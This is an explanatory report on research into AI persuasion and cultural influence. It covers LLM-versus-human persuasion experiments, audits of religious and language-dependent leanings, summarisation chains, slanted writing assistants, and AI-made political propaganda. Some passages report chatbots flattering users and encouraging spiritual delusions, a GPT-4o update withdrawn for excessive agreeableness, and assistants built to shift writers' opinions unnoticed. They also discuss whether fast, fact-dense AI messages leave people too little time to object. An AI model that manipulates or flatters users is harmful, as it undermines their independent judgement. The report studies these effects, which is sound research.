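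| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition; £30 an hour and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned up to about £15 per conversation, in proportion to how persuasive they were compared with the AI, and averaged £8 to £8.50. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves. Poor motivation is therefore unlikely to explain their defeat.

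The AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the proposal and among those who knew less about it. People who already rated a proposal highly had less room to raise their rating, which may partly explain the larger lead among initial opponents.

An average could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. Most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations, too few to measure one person well, so the statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group average. This would understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. But a second analysis without this adjustment still found no more people who appeared to beat the AI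 than chance would produce. Exceptional persuaders may exist, but there can't have been many in these groups.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages were then 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards, comparing each group with the AI in its own experiment.

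Hackenburg and colleagues also tried handicapping the AI. In the first experiment, a debater's typical message had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. They then delayed the AI's replies to about 92 seconds and tried to cut its messages to about 51 words.

LLMs obey length limits only loosely, so each day the researchers gave each model a new target:

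next target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

Here E is the desired average length, p is the share of planned conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words after 40 percent of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. This matched the AI's average length to the debaters', though not the length of each message. The final average was 55 words.

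With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The same LLMs, still instructed to use information, made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. This may also explain why GPT-4 did no better than people in the Hebrew experiment, where another LLM had shortened its messages.

The handicap changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The answer bears on whether the AI was manipulating people, because Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. If so, presenting many facts quickly would reduce counterarguing, as an absorbing story is supposed to do.

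Participants weren't good at checking the facts. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. To test whether haste made this worse, researchers could keep the long messages but make people wait ninety seconds before replying. If the AI's lead shrank, that would show that part of it had depended on giving people too little time to think.

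### Human stories against AI facts

The human persuaders could use any approach they liked. In 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's, and no more persuasive than the human conversations that relied mainly on facts.

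This is some evidence against the idea that a human storyteller has a natural advantage over a machine that presents many facts. It is weak evidence about stories themselves, because persuaders chose their own approach, and someone may turn to a story because the facts have already failed. The 71 percent figure also combines three approaches, so poor results from careful listening could hide good results from stories. An LLM that followed a listening strategy did do badly in the 2025 experiments.

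The more serious gap is that the study didn't compare an AI's stories with a person's. Hackenburg and colleagues told the LLMs to use information, so the AI won with the approach that suited it best, and neither side had to use a national myth or a symbol. To test shared narratives, researchers would need to ask both the AI and the debaters to argue for the home-care tax once from figures and once from the British home front. If the AI led by 5 points with figures and by 1 point with the home front, its advantage would come mostly from supplying information. If it led by 8 points with the home front, Harari would have a much stronger case.

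Hölbling and colleagues would expect the first result. In the studies they reviewed, people tended to write more vivid and personal messages, while LLMs tended to write more analytical ones. They therefore propose that LLMs do best where facts matter and less well where a message depends on emotion or an authentic story, but this is their interpretation of the texts and they did not test it. The tie between the teacher and Claude suggests that even a strong personal story may not be enough to beat an LLM, though Claude did not have to tell one.

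Typed conversation between strangers may also understate how persuasive human storytellers can be. The canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, and their partners had no reason to trust them. A grandmother who tells her family about rationing is persuasive partly because they know she lived through it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead over strangers may not hold against people the audience already trusts.

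### Giving money away

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

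Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more.

Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on stirring their emotions and making them feel like the kind of person who gives. This is surprising because Claude was instructed to supply facts about results. Facts about children's lives may be moving even without much of a plot. It is also possible, as Hackenburg and colleagues mention, that people who felt persuaded rated their partner highly on everything.

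The result makes it less likely that AI's advantage exists only in questionnaires. But the participants were deciding whether to donate from a pound they had just been given, to a charity that few people object to. People who give away 21 pence more of a windfall may be no more willing to set up a monthly payment from their own accounts.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. The table gives the effects for the conversations that they could follow up:

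| Persuader | Effect at once | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95 percent interval for the later effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Its lead over people had fallen to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant, while the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision about four and a half months later.

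Most persuasion experiments end within minutes, so it is notable that any effect remained. Its persistence also makes it less plausible that participants had merely given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The AI's effect faded no faster than the human one, which suggests that the AI did not work only by rushing people past their objections, because opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last.

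There is no sign here that the effects of the human conversations lasted better than those of the AI conversations, although the humans relied more on stories, values and listening and the AI presented many facts. Graeber and colleagues' finding that stories kept their influence overnight much better than statistics might have led us to expect a difference. But the interval for the human effect is wide enough to include a loss no worse than the AI's, and people's own reports of their approach are a poor guide to what the other person remembered. Repeated follow-ups of randomly assigned stories and facts would test this better.

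The follow-up came too late to show how quickly the effects fell. In the experiment with the teacher's video, more than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, but that experiment used a different model, which argued about one American policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also hadn't planned the follow-up, though the results held up after they accounted for participants who didn't return.

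### From one conversation to a whole population

All these figures describe people who took part in a conversation. A campaign wants to know how far it has moved a whole population, and for that it needs to multiply:

average shift = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Suppose 5 percent of a country's adults complete a conversation with an AI as persuasive as those in the experiments. The average opinion in the country moves by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.1 points will remain several months later. For comparison, suppose that 60 percent of adults read a leaflet that moves them by only 1 point:

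| Message | Share reached | Effect per person | Average shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI conversation, at once | 5% | 12.9 points | 0.65 points |
| AI conversation, months later | 5% | 1.9 points | 0.10 points |
| Human conversation, at once | 5% | 7.3 points | 0.37 points |
| Leaflet (invented), at once | 60% | 1 point | 0.60 points |

The leaflet does nearly as well as the AI overall, although its effect per person is almost thirteen times weaker. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on a message's effect per person and too little on how many people see it.

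AI does remove one obstacle to reaching many people, the labour of talking to them. In a country with 50 million adults, 5 percent is 2.5 million people. Talking to each of them individually for 14 minutes would take human persuaders nearly 600,000 hours and cost £7 million, even at the laypeople's £12 an hour. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents in computing costs per conversation, which would come to $125,000 for 2.5 million. Longer conversations with newer models could cost more, but wages would no longer be the main expense.

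Getting people to talk to a chatbot is harder. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's social media platforms that invited people to chat with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which computing made up little more than 1 percent. Even when the advertisement offered $1 for taking part and carried a university's name, only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw it (0.9 percent) typed at least two messages. At that rate, the shift in the example would be about 0.11 points immediately and less than 0.02 points after some months.

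The people who responded on Meta were also less engaged than the paid participants in the experiments, so the effect on each may have been smaller. The people a campaign most wants to reach may be the least likely to reply. Opponents of the home-care tax, for example, have the most room to change their minds, but many would scroll past an invitation to hear the case for it.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that AI could be cheaper than advertising, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100. The comparison assumes that the human video keeps only 1 percent of its survey effect when people watch at home, where they pay less attention, and that the AI keeps all of its effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest answer from 12 experts who were asked how much of the video's effect would remain outside a survey. Their median answer was 14 percent, which would lower the cost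 of advertising to about $7 per voter. If the AI's effect also fell to 14 percent, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the low figure because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and people who choose to chat may well pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to finish. But either side could have the advantage, and nobody has measured the quantity that determines which one does.

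In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site linked to Russia that began using GPT-3 in September 2023 to rewrite its stories. The site then published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before the change. In a survey experiment, the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. However, publishing more articles doesn't necessarily mean that the site gained readers.

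A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to pay to get people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. Most of those users want help with something else, and an unrequested argument about income tax would annoy many of them. But some ask about politics anyway, and the company doesn't have to pay to reach them. The AI's advantage per conversation could matter most in this situation.

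### When the other side replies

None of the experiments let an opponent answer the AI. In a campaign, both sides might use equally good LLMs. If each reached the same share of similar people, the average shift would be about zero, even if every conversation moved someone by 12.9 points. If one side reached 5 percent of the population and the other 4 percent, the average shift would be about 0.13 points (0.01 × 12.9).

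Suppose that both sides reach 5 percent of the population, but one has AI and the other has only human persuaders as good as those in the experiments. The side with AI gains 0.05 × (12.9 − 7.3), or 0.28 points. If both sides had the same AI, one would gain as much by reaching an extra 2.2 percent of the population. These calculations assume that opposing effects cancel, which nobody has tested for AI conversations. They also use effects measured in a quiet survey, whereas campaign contact in American general elections has had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate.

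Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone depends on a few LLMs, the companies that build them gain power too, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for. Equal access wouldn't prevent this. On the other hand, a small charity that can't afford canvassers might use an LLM to compete with a rich opponent.

The AI must also overcome what people already believe. Its lead was smaller among people who knew more about the proposal, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. A shared narrative may be even harder to overcome in a 14-minute conversation, since people absorb it over years of films, school lessons and family talk. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't select any of its ten policy proposals for having a national story that favoured one side.

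The calculation above counts only people who talk with the AI, but they may repeat what they heard. If each person in the 5 percent told two others about the Harrises, and each of those moved by 1 point, the population would shift by another 0.05 × 2 × 1, or 0.1 points. That is about as much as would remain from the conversations after several months. A story about one family is probably easier to retell than 37 factual claims. If so, an AI that told a memorable story could be less persuasive in each conversation than one that listed facts, and still move more people.

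## Cultural content that AI systems produce without being asked

The LLMs in those contests had instructions to persuade somebody. Most chatbot users want something else, such as advice, a summary or help with an email. The output may still draw on one culture's stories, values and symbols more than another's, even though neither the user nor the company asked for this.

Researchers usually look for such leanings with an audit, in which they put the same questions to several LLMs and score the answers. An audit can reveal a tendency in the output, but only an experiment with people can show whether it affects what they write or think. Reports about individual users and AI agents show that something can happen, but not how often it does or what caused it.

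### Advice about changing religion

In an early audit, Abubakar Abid and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 complete sentences about followers of different religions. Violence appeared in 66 percent of the completions about Muslims, compared with 5 to 15 percent for other religions.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, looked for subtler leanings. A simulated user told each of 20 LLMs that he had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. The 14 options, which included atheism and agnosticism, gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible changes, and so 3,640 answers in total. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

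For each religion, the researchers compared the answers to people who wanted to join it with the answers to people who wanted to leave it:

preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

If a model's answers score an average of 5 for people joining a religion and 4.5 for people leaving it, its preference for that religion is +0.5. A chatbot that encourages every plan would score high on both, and the subtraction removes that effect. However, every answer about leaving one religion is also an answer about joining another, so a model's preferences for the 14 options always add up to zero. A religion can therefore score high partly because others on the list score low.

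On average, the answers most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and least favoured the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models leaned towards Catholicism and away from the Jehovah's Witnesses. The average for Buddhism was close to zero because opposite leanings cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured it, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. A Buddhist with doubts might therefore be encouraged to stay in the faith or leave it depending on which company's chatbot she uses.

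To check the scores, six people rated 28 of the answers, four from each level of GPT 5.4's scale. GPT 5.4 came within one point of their consensus in 88 percent of comparisons. That is good agreement, though the raters belonged to the research group and had bias in mind. One of the researchers then searched the passages that had most influenced the raters for techniques from a well-known list by the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

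| Technique | What it looked like | Answers, out of 28 |
|---|---|---:|
| Commitment and consistency | Presenting the change as in keeping with the user's beliefs, or suggesting small first steps | 23 |
| Authority | Referring to clergy, scholars, scripture or documented history | 17 |
| Social proof | Mentioning that many people have similar doubts | 9 |
| Liking | Warmth and praise for the user's search | 7 |
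| Reciprocity, scarcity or unity | None found | 0 |

"Unity" is Cialdini's term for an appeal to shared identity, so it is the technique closest to a flag or a national myth. Its absence from these 28 answers is only weak evidence that such appeals are rare. Even a random sample of 28 could plausibly contain none if the true rate were as high as about 10 percent, and this sample wasn't random. It contained as many extreme answers as moderate ones, so the other counts don't measure how common each technique is in ordinary answers.

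A chatbot can also draw on a religion's shared stories without claiming to belong to it. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to explore his doubts through prayer and scripture. Grok 4.20 suggested in one answer that a lasting pull towards a faith might be what Christians call grace. Someone with a Christian upbringing would recognise that narrative, but Cialdini's list does not include it.

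Israelsen and colleagues decline to call these leanings bias, and some of the answers support their caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discouraged a Jewish user from becoming a Jehovah's Witness by mentioning failed prophecies and the psychological harm that former members report. A person making this decision would want to know about both, so the answer could count as rational persuasion as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. Researchers could test whether a religion's reputation also affects the answers by replacing its name with a description of its rules. If the answers then became much friendlier, the models had probably been responding to the name as well as the facts.

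The leanings probably don't come from general web text alone. Differences between models, including in how they treated particular religions, accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues suspect the training that companies give their models after the first stage, although the companies' original text collections also differ. The audit had no human users, so it doesn't show whether such advice has led anyone to change religion.

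### The language of the question

The same LLM can also lean differently in different languages. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes an audit by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang. They gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, an LLM from the Chinese company Baidu, 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

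The answers in Chinese gave more weight to relationships and circumstances, which fits what psychologists have found when comparing East Asians with Americans. For example, both models chose circles that overlapped more to represent a person and her family or colleagues. They also rated it more likely that two kindergarten children who fight would become lovers as adults.

Lu, Song and Zhang then asked GPT for business advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the example of an insurance company choosing between two slogans. GPT favoured "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." when asked in English, but leaned towards a version about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese.

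The researchers measured which slogan the model recommended, without involving customers or advertisers. They think such leanings could shape people's decisions, but this is an inference. A Chinese firm that asks in Chinese may be getting good advice about Chinese customers. Zhang gives a more worrying example in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). People in Singapore and Malaysia often use English, so they may get answers that lean towards American individualism without any reason to suspect it.

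It isn't clear how general the finding is. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, point out that each of the original tests had only 4 to 12 questions, so repeating them 100 times shows little about how the models would answer other questions. They wrote 30 to 60 questions per test and put them to eight newer LLMs. The language made almost no difference overall, and the few effects they found varied across models and tests. The journal that had published the original study declined their critique.

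Sun and Wang may have removed the difference they were looking for in at least one test, which examined whether models attribute people's behaviour to personality or circumstances. They told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both English and Chinese, and Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a very similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones. Sun and Wang also could not reuse the original questions, because Lu, Song and Zhang had not released them.

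Other audits also found mixed results. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt shifted part of a landscape task in the expected direction and a scene-interpretation task in the opposite direction. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o read about someone with signs of depression and rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The average rating was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese. It also rated the depression itself slightly higher in English, but slightly higher when the person described was Chinese and lived in China, so the Chinese language and the Chinese cultural details had opposite effects on that rating.

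The effect of language looks more consistent on political questions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, wherever its developer was based. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that the models it covers, which take pictures as well as text, followed the Chinese state's framing in 16 percent of answers in Chinese and 6 percent in English. They refused to answer slightly less often in Chinese, so a user would more often have received a slanted answer than a refusal.

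State media are a likely source of the cultural content that AI systems produce without being asked. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found evidence that articles from Chinese state-controlled outlets enter AI training data and can influence answers about China. The influence could be stronger in languages with less text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media from one country or another make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur. Governments commissioned these articles, even if nobody planned for chatbots to repeat them.

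This may also be why political leanings are steadier than psychological ones. Chinese censors have removed one side of certain political arguments from much of the Chinese-language web, but they don't impose a view on whether quarrelling children will fall in love. The English answers aren't neutral either, since English text also repeats certain stories about China.

### What LLMs keep when they retell a story

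To study how stories change, psychologists have long had one volunteer read a story and retell it to the next, as in the game of telephone. People in these "transmission chains" tend to keep negative details better than positive ones, and they also tend to keep social information and details that fit a stereotype, as *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* notes.

In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield repeated five such experiments with ChatGPT in place of the volunteers. ChatGPT summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, and so on. It kept the same kinds of detail that people had kept, along with threats and creatures that defy biology. The researchers had asked it only to shorten the text, not to favour stereotypes.

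Retellings that keep threats and stereotypes would suit a campaigner well, since many political myths feature a threat and a stereotyped enemy. But Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, and retellers also add new ones. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people rated retellings by humans and by ChatGPT. The emotions in the retellings stayed fairly stable, and the human retellers invented more than ChatGPT did. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions another study in which LLMs, unlike people, drifted strongly towards factual information.

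Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used much longer chains in *Lost Before Translation*. They wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to pass on the important parts to the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

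On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. What Ghafouri and Ferrara call narrative anchors, such as people and places, lasted best. Quotations, expressions of doubt and evidence such as survey percentages quickly disappeared. At the end, they asked the model to write for a human reader, but it didn't restore the missing material, which was no longer in the text it had received.

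Suppose the Harris leaflet had included a survey showing how many families are in the same position. After several rounds of AI summary, readers might still learn about the daughter in Leeds who gave up her job but not how common her situation is. Without that information, they could assume the Harris family is typical, even though nobody in the chain had tried to mislead them.

In four further studies, Ghafouri and Ferrara followed texts that differed in certainty, balance, argument and emotion. The chains weakened emotions, especially negative moral ones such as outrage. This suggests that repeated AI summaries could make a story of national humiliation less stirring. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Acerbi and Stubbersfield, because a summary can keep the fact that a child died and leave out the grief.

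Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave some people the original texts and others the versions from the end of the chains. Those who read the AI-transmitted versions found them more credible and polished, despite the lost evidence. They also remembered fewer facts and noticed less balance between viewpoints. The chains ran to 100 summaries, more than most news will ever go through, but the steep early losses suggest that much shorter chains could matter too.

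### Suggestions while people write

An LLM that finishes people's sentences might influence the writers themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept them by pressing Tab.

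Although the prompt didn't mention any country, GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. It adapted its suggestions once a writer had typed something Indian.

With AI suggestions, Indian and American texts became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning. A program that predicted each writer's country from the email was right 83 percent of the time without the suggestions and 60 percent with them. Always choosing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of the clues to a writer's country.

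Part of this convergence needs no cultural explanation, because GPT-4o supplied about half of the Indians' text and 42 percent of the Americans', so any two texts came partly from the same model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared each group's AI-assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. Suggestions made Indian writing more like unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing more like unaided Indian writing by 0.12. This suggests that GPT-4o's usual style is closer to the American one, but the gap is small.

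The evidence is also less certain than the paper's statistical tests imply. The comparison without AI contains 2,784 pairs of texts, but only 53 people wrote the texts, and each Indian text appears in 29 pairs. One unusual writer can therefore shift dozens of results that the tests treat as separate.

It is less clear that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants chose sushi with AI, and none did without it. If the suggestions had no effect, chance alone would put all three in the AI group about one time in five. The share who chose Christmas was almost the same in both groups, at 3 of 24 without AI and 5 of 36 with it.

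The descriptions may have changed more than the choices. Agarwal and colleagues print two essays on the Hindu festival of Diwali. The unaided writer mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. The writer with AI help describes "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any holiday. The essays are by different people and were chosen to illustrate the point. But if the pattern is general, it would be a small example of the slow cultural drift that Guilbeault and colleagues expect, in which people keep their symbols but lose some of the stories attached to them.

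Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone felt differently about Diwali afterwards. In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, then surveyed their opinions. Some had help from an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Those participants wrote more in favour of that side, and the opinions they gave in the survey leaned the same way.

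Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found similar shifts on several political issues, such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were one-sided. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions presented as fixed text, possibly because people treat an argument as their own once they have helped to write it. If so, a writing assistant differs from a leaflet or a debater, whose words clearly belong to somebody else.

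The shifts in opinion in these experiments came from a slant that the researchers chose. The Indian experiment used an assistant whose slant nobody had chosen, but it did not measure opinions. A further experiment could give Indian writers an ordinary assistant and a question on which Indian and American customs differ, such as whether grown children should live with their parents, and then survey the writers' views. This would show whether an assistant's default slant can change people's views as well as their writing.

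### Spiritual stories from chatbots and agents

Since 2025 there have been many reports of chatbots producing stories about awakening and hidden truth. The best documented come from Anthropic's tests of its own model, Claude Opus 4. The company's safety report on the model, published in May 2025, included an analysis of 200 conversations between two copies of it. Each conversation lasted 30 turns, and nobody had set a topic.

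The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. Many conversations moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, then to Sanskrit words, emojis or near silence. One contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

When two copies of a model talk to each other, they share the same leanings, and each tends to agree with what the other has just written. If each reply were 10 percent more mystical than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as mystical after 30 steps (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). A faint tendency picked up from science fiction, books on meditation and online discussions of machine minds could therefore come to dominate the conversation, even if nothing in the model resembles a religious experience.

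Reports about human users are harder to assess. In the same month, *Rolling Stone* published an article by Miles Klee in which people described partners and relatives who had come to believe that ChatGPT was giving them a spiritual mission. The chatbot had addressed one man as "spiral starchild" and another as "spark bearer". These accounts, mostly from worried family members, establish that ChatGPT produced such language and that some users took it seriously, but not what the users would have believed without a chatbot.

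In September 2025 Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, described a large number of Reddit accounts that posted messages from supposedly awakened AI personalities. The messages repeatedly featured spirals, "recursion" and mysterious written signs. Many of the users had the same model, and Lopez found that they also shared "seeds", pieces of text meant to call up a similar personality in somebody else's chatbot. A seed about spirals would probably lead the next chatbot to write about spirals too, so the same symbols could recur without each user discovering them separately.

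Public reports also overrepresent unusual conversations, because people whose chatbots gave ordinary answers to questions about God had little reason to post them. OpenAI said in spring 2025 that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If only one user in a million had developed a story of this kind, there would have been 500 cases, enough to fill a forum and give journalists material for months. Lopez searched specifically for awakened personalities, so her collection can't show how common they were.

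Flattery probably contributed too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model too agreeable. An agreeable chatbot will usually develop a user's mystical idea further, just as the second copy of Claude developed the first copy's ideas. But some users' stories began before that update, so the update can't explain all of them.

The most elaborate case from 2026 involved AI agents, programs that use an LLM to act without a person approving every step. In January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where agents were supposed to post while humans watched. Within days, accounts there had produced a religion called Crustafarianism, with prophets, scriptures and symbols based on lobsters shedding their shells. Many newspapers treated it as a faith that machines had invented.

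Many of the agents ran on a program now called OpenClaw, which had a lobster as its mascot, so they had all received the symbol from the same human source. Owners could also tell their agents what to post. Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, used the timing of posts to estimate whether an agent or its owner was behind them, since agents post at regular intervals when left alone and less regularly when their owners intervene. He found no viral story on Moltbook that had clearly started with an agent acting alone.

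## AI-made symbols and stories in wars, elections and political movements

The owners of the Moltbook agents may have planned much of the lobster religion themselves. In politics, people have used AI more openly to make new versions of old symbols. In 2026 a pro-Iranian group depicted the American president as a Lego figure, and the president shared a picture of himself as a Christ-like healer. These cases show what people choose to depict when AI makes almost any scene easy to produce. They are much weaker evidence of whether the pictures changed anyone's judgement, because the available figures are mostly views, followers and dollars.

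### Fakes that nobody believes

Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Ebrahimi Fard coined the word "slopaganda" in a late 2025 paper. "Slop" is the common term for careless AI-made content. They define propaganda as communication intended to manipulate beliefs, emotions, attention, memory and other mental processes for political ends, and slopaganda is AI slop that serves this purpose. The definition depends on the maker's intent, so an account that praises a president only to sell hats would not clearly qualify.

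In The Telegraph India, the coiners of the word give the example of an AI-made video that Trump posted in October 2025. It showed him wearing a crown and flying a fighter jet that dropped excrement on protesters. They point out that nobody thinks he really flew the plane. They argue that such a video expresses a feeling and creates an association, and that it works best on distracted people who see similar things repeatedly while scrolling.

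Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab have collected thousands of political deepfakes, a term they also use for fakes that fool nobody. The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on a CNN report, describes their four types:

| | Looks real | Plainly unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks someone | Darkfake: shows an opponent doing or saying something discreditable | Foefake: mocks an opponent |
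| Flatters someone | Glowfake: makes a person look better than the reality | Fanfake: raises a person to a superhero or a god, to excite supporters |

The unreal types can still have a political use because mockery and hero worship don't require anyone to believe that the scene happened. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Axios, 2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor said that people who see a public figure doing something bad might feel worse about that person even if they know the video is synthetic. This fits Green and Brock's finding that it made little difference whether readers thought a story was fact or fiction, although O'Connor was describing a possibility, not an experimental result.

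The flag experiment's failed replication is a reason to doubt that association alone has much effect. But a foefake has one advantage over those flags because it attaches the symbol to the person viewers are judging. To test whether this matters, researchers could show one group a plastic Trump conspiring with a plastic Satan and another group the same scene with a plastic fireman in Satan's place, then ask both groups a week later what they think of Trump.

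### Lego figures in a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, a group called Akhbar Enfejari ("Explosive News") published AI-made videos in the style of the Lego films. *Pro-Iran groups have used AI to troll Trump*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, describes the videos. In one, an Iranian commander raps about destroying American bases while Trump falls into a bullseye made of the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

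The group told the Associated Press that it was just some friends in Iran, working unpaid on their own laptops. Mahsa Alimardani of Witness, a human rights organisation, doubts this. Iran had severely restricted the internet, and she thinks anyone with enough bandwidth to upload such videos must be cooperating with the government, officially or unofficially. State media also reposted some of the group's work. This is fair circumstantial evidence of official support, but it doesn't show who wrote the jokes.

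The jokes drew largely on American culture. Onmanorama's *From Christ to lego Trump* describes a sobbing Trump eating a taco, a reference to the taunt "Trump Always Chickens Out". A rap track used his television catchphrase, "You're fired", against him. Other videos offered a story about why the war was happening, as well as insults. They presented Iran's attacks as revenge for many grievances and mentioned Malcolm X and the Palestinians.

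Onmanorama argues that AI let pro-Iranian groups do without the translators, editors and broadcasters that such videos used to need. Analysts interviewed by the Associated Press credited the videos' cultural knowledge to a decades-old government propaganda programme. Both could be right. If people who knew American politics chose the material and an AI system drew it, the videos are evidence that AI can produce cultural cues cheaply, but not that it can find the right ones by itself.

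The White House also used popular culture, with less need for AI. On 6 March it posted footage of what appeared to be a real strike on a truck in Iran, opening with a famous line from the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The word "wasted" flashed across the screen, as it does when a character in the game dies.

The Lego videos got millions of views, but the Associated Press reported that their influence was unclear. The removal of several of the group's Instagram and YouTube accounts shows only that the platforms' staff or software flagged them, though Onmanorama treats the removals as a sign of impact.

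A view count is weak evidence of how much the videos changed opinion. Suppose they had 50 million views and the average viewer watched five, which makes 10 million viewers. If 40 percent were American adults, the videos reached 4 million of them, or about 1.5 percent of the adult population. If each became 1 point more opposed to the war, average opinion among American adults moved by 0.015 points. All these figures are invented, and changing them could easily make the shift ten times larger or smaller. If the viewers were mostly people who already hated the war, it could be close to zero.

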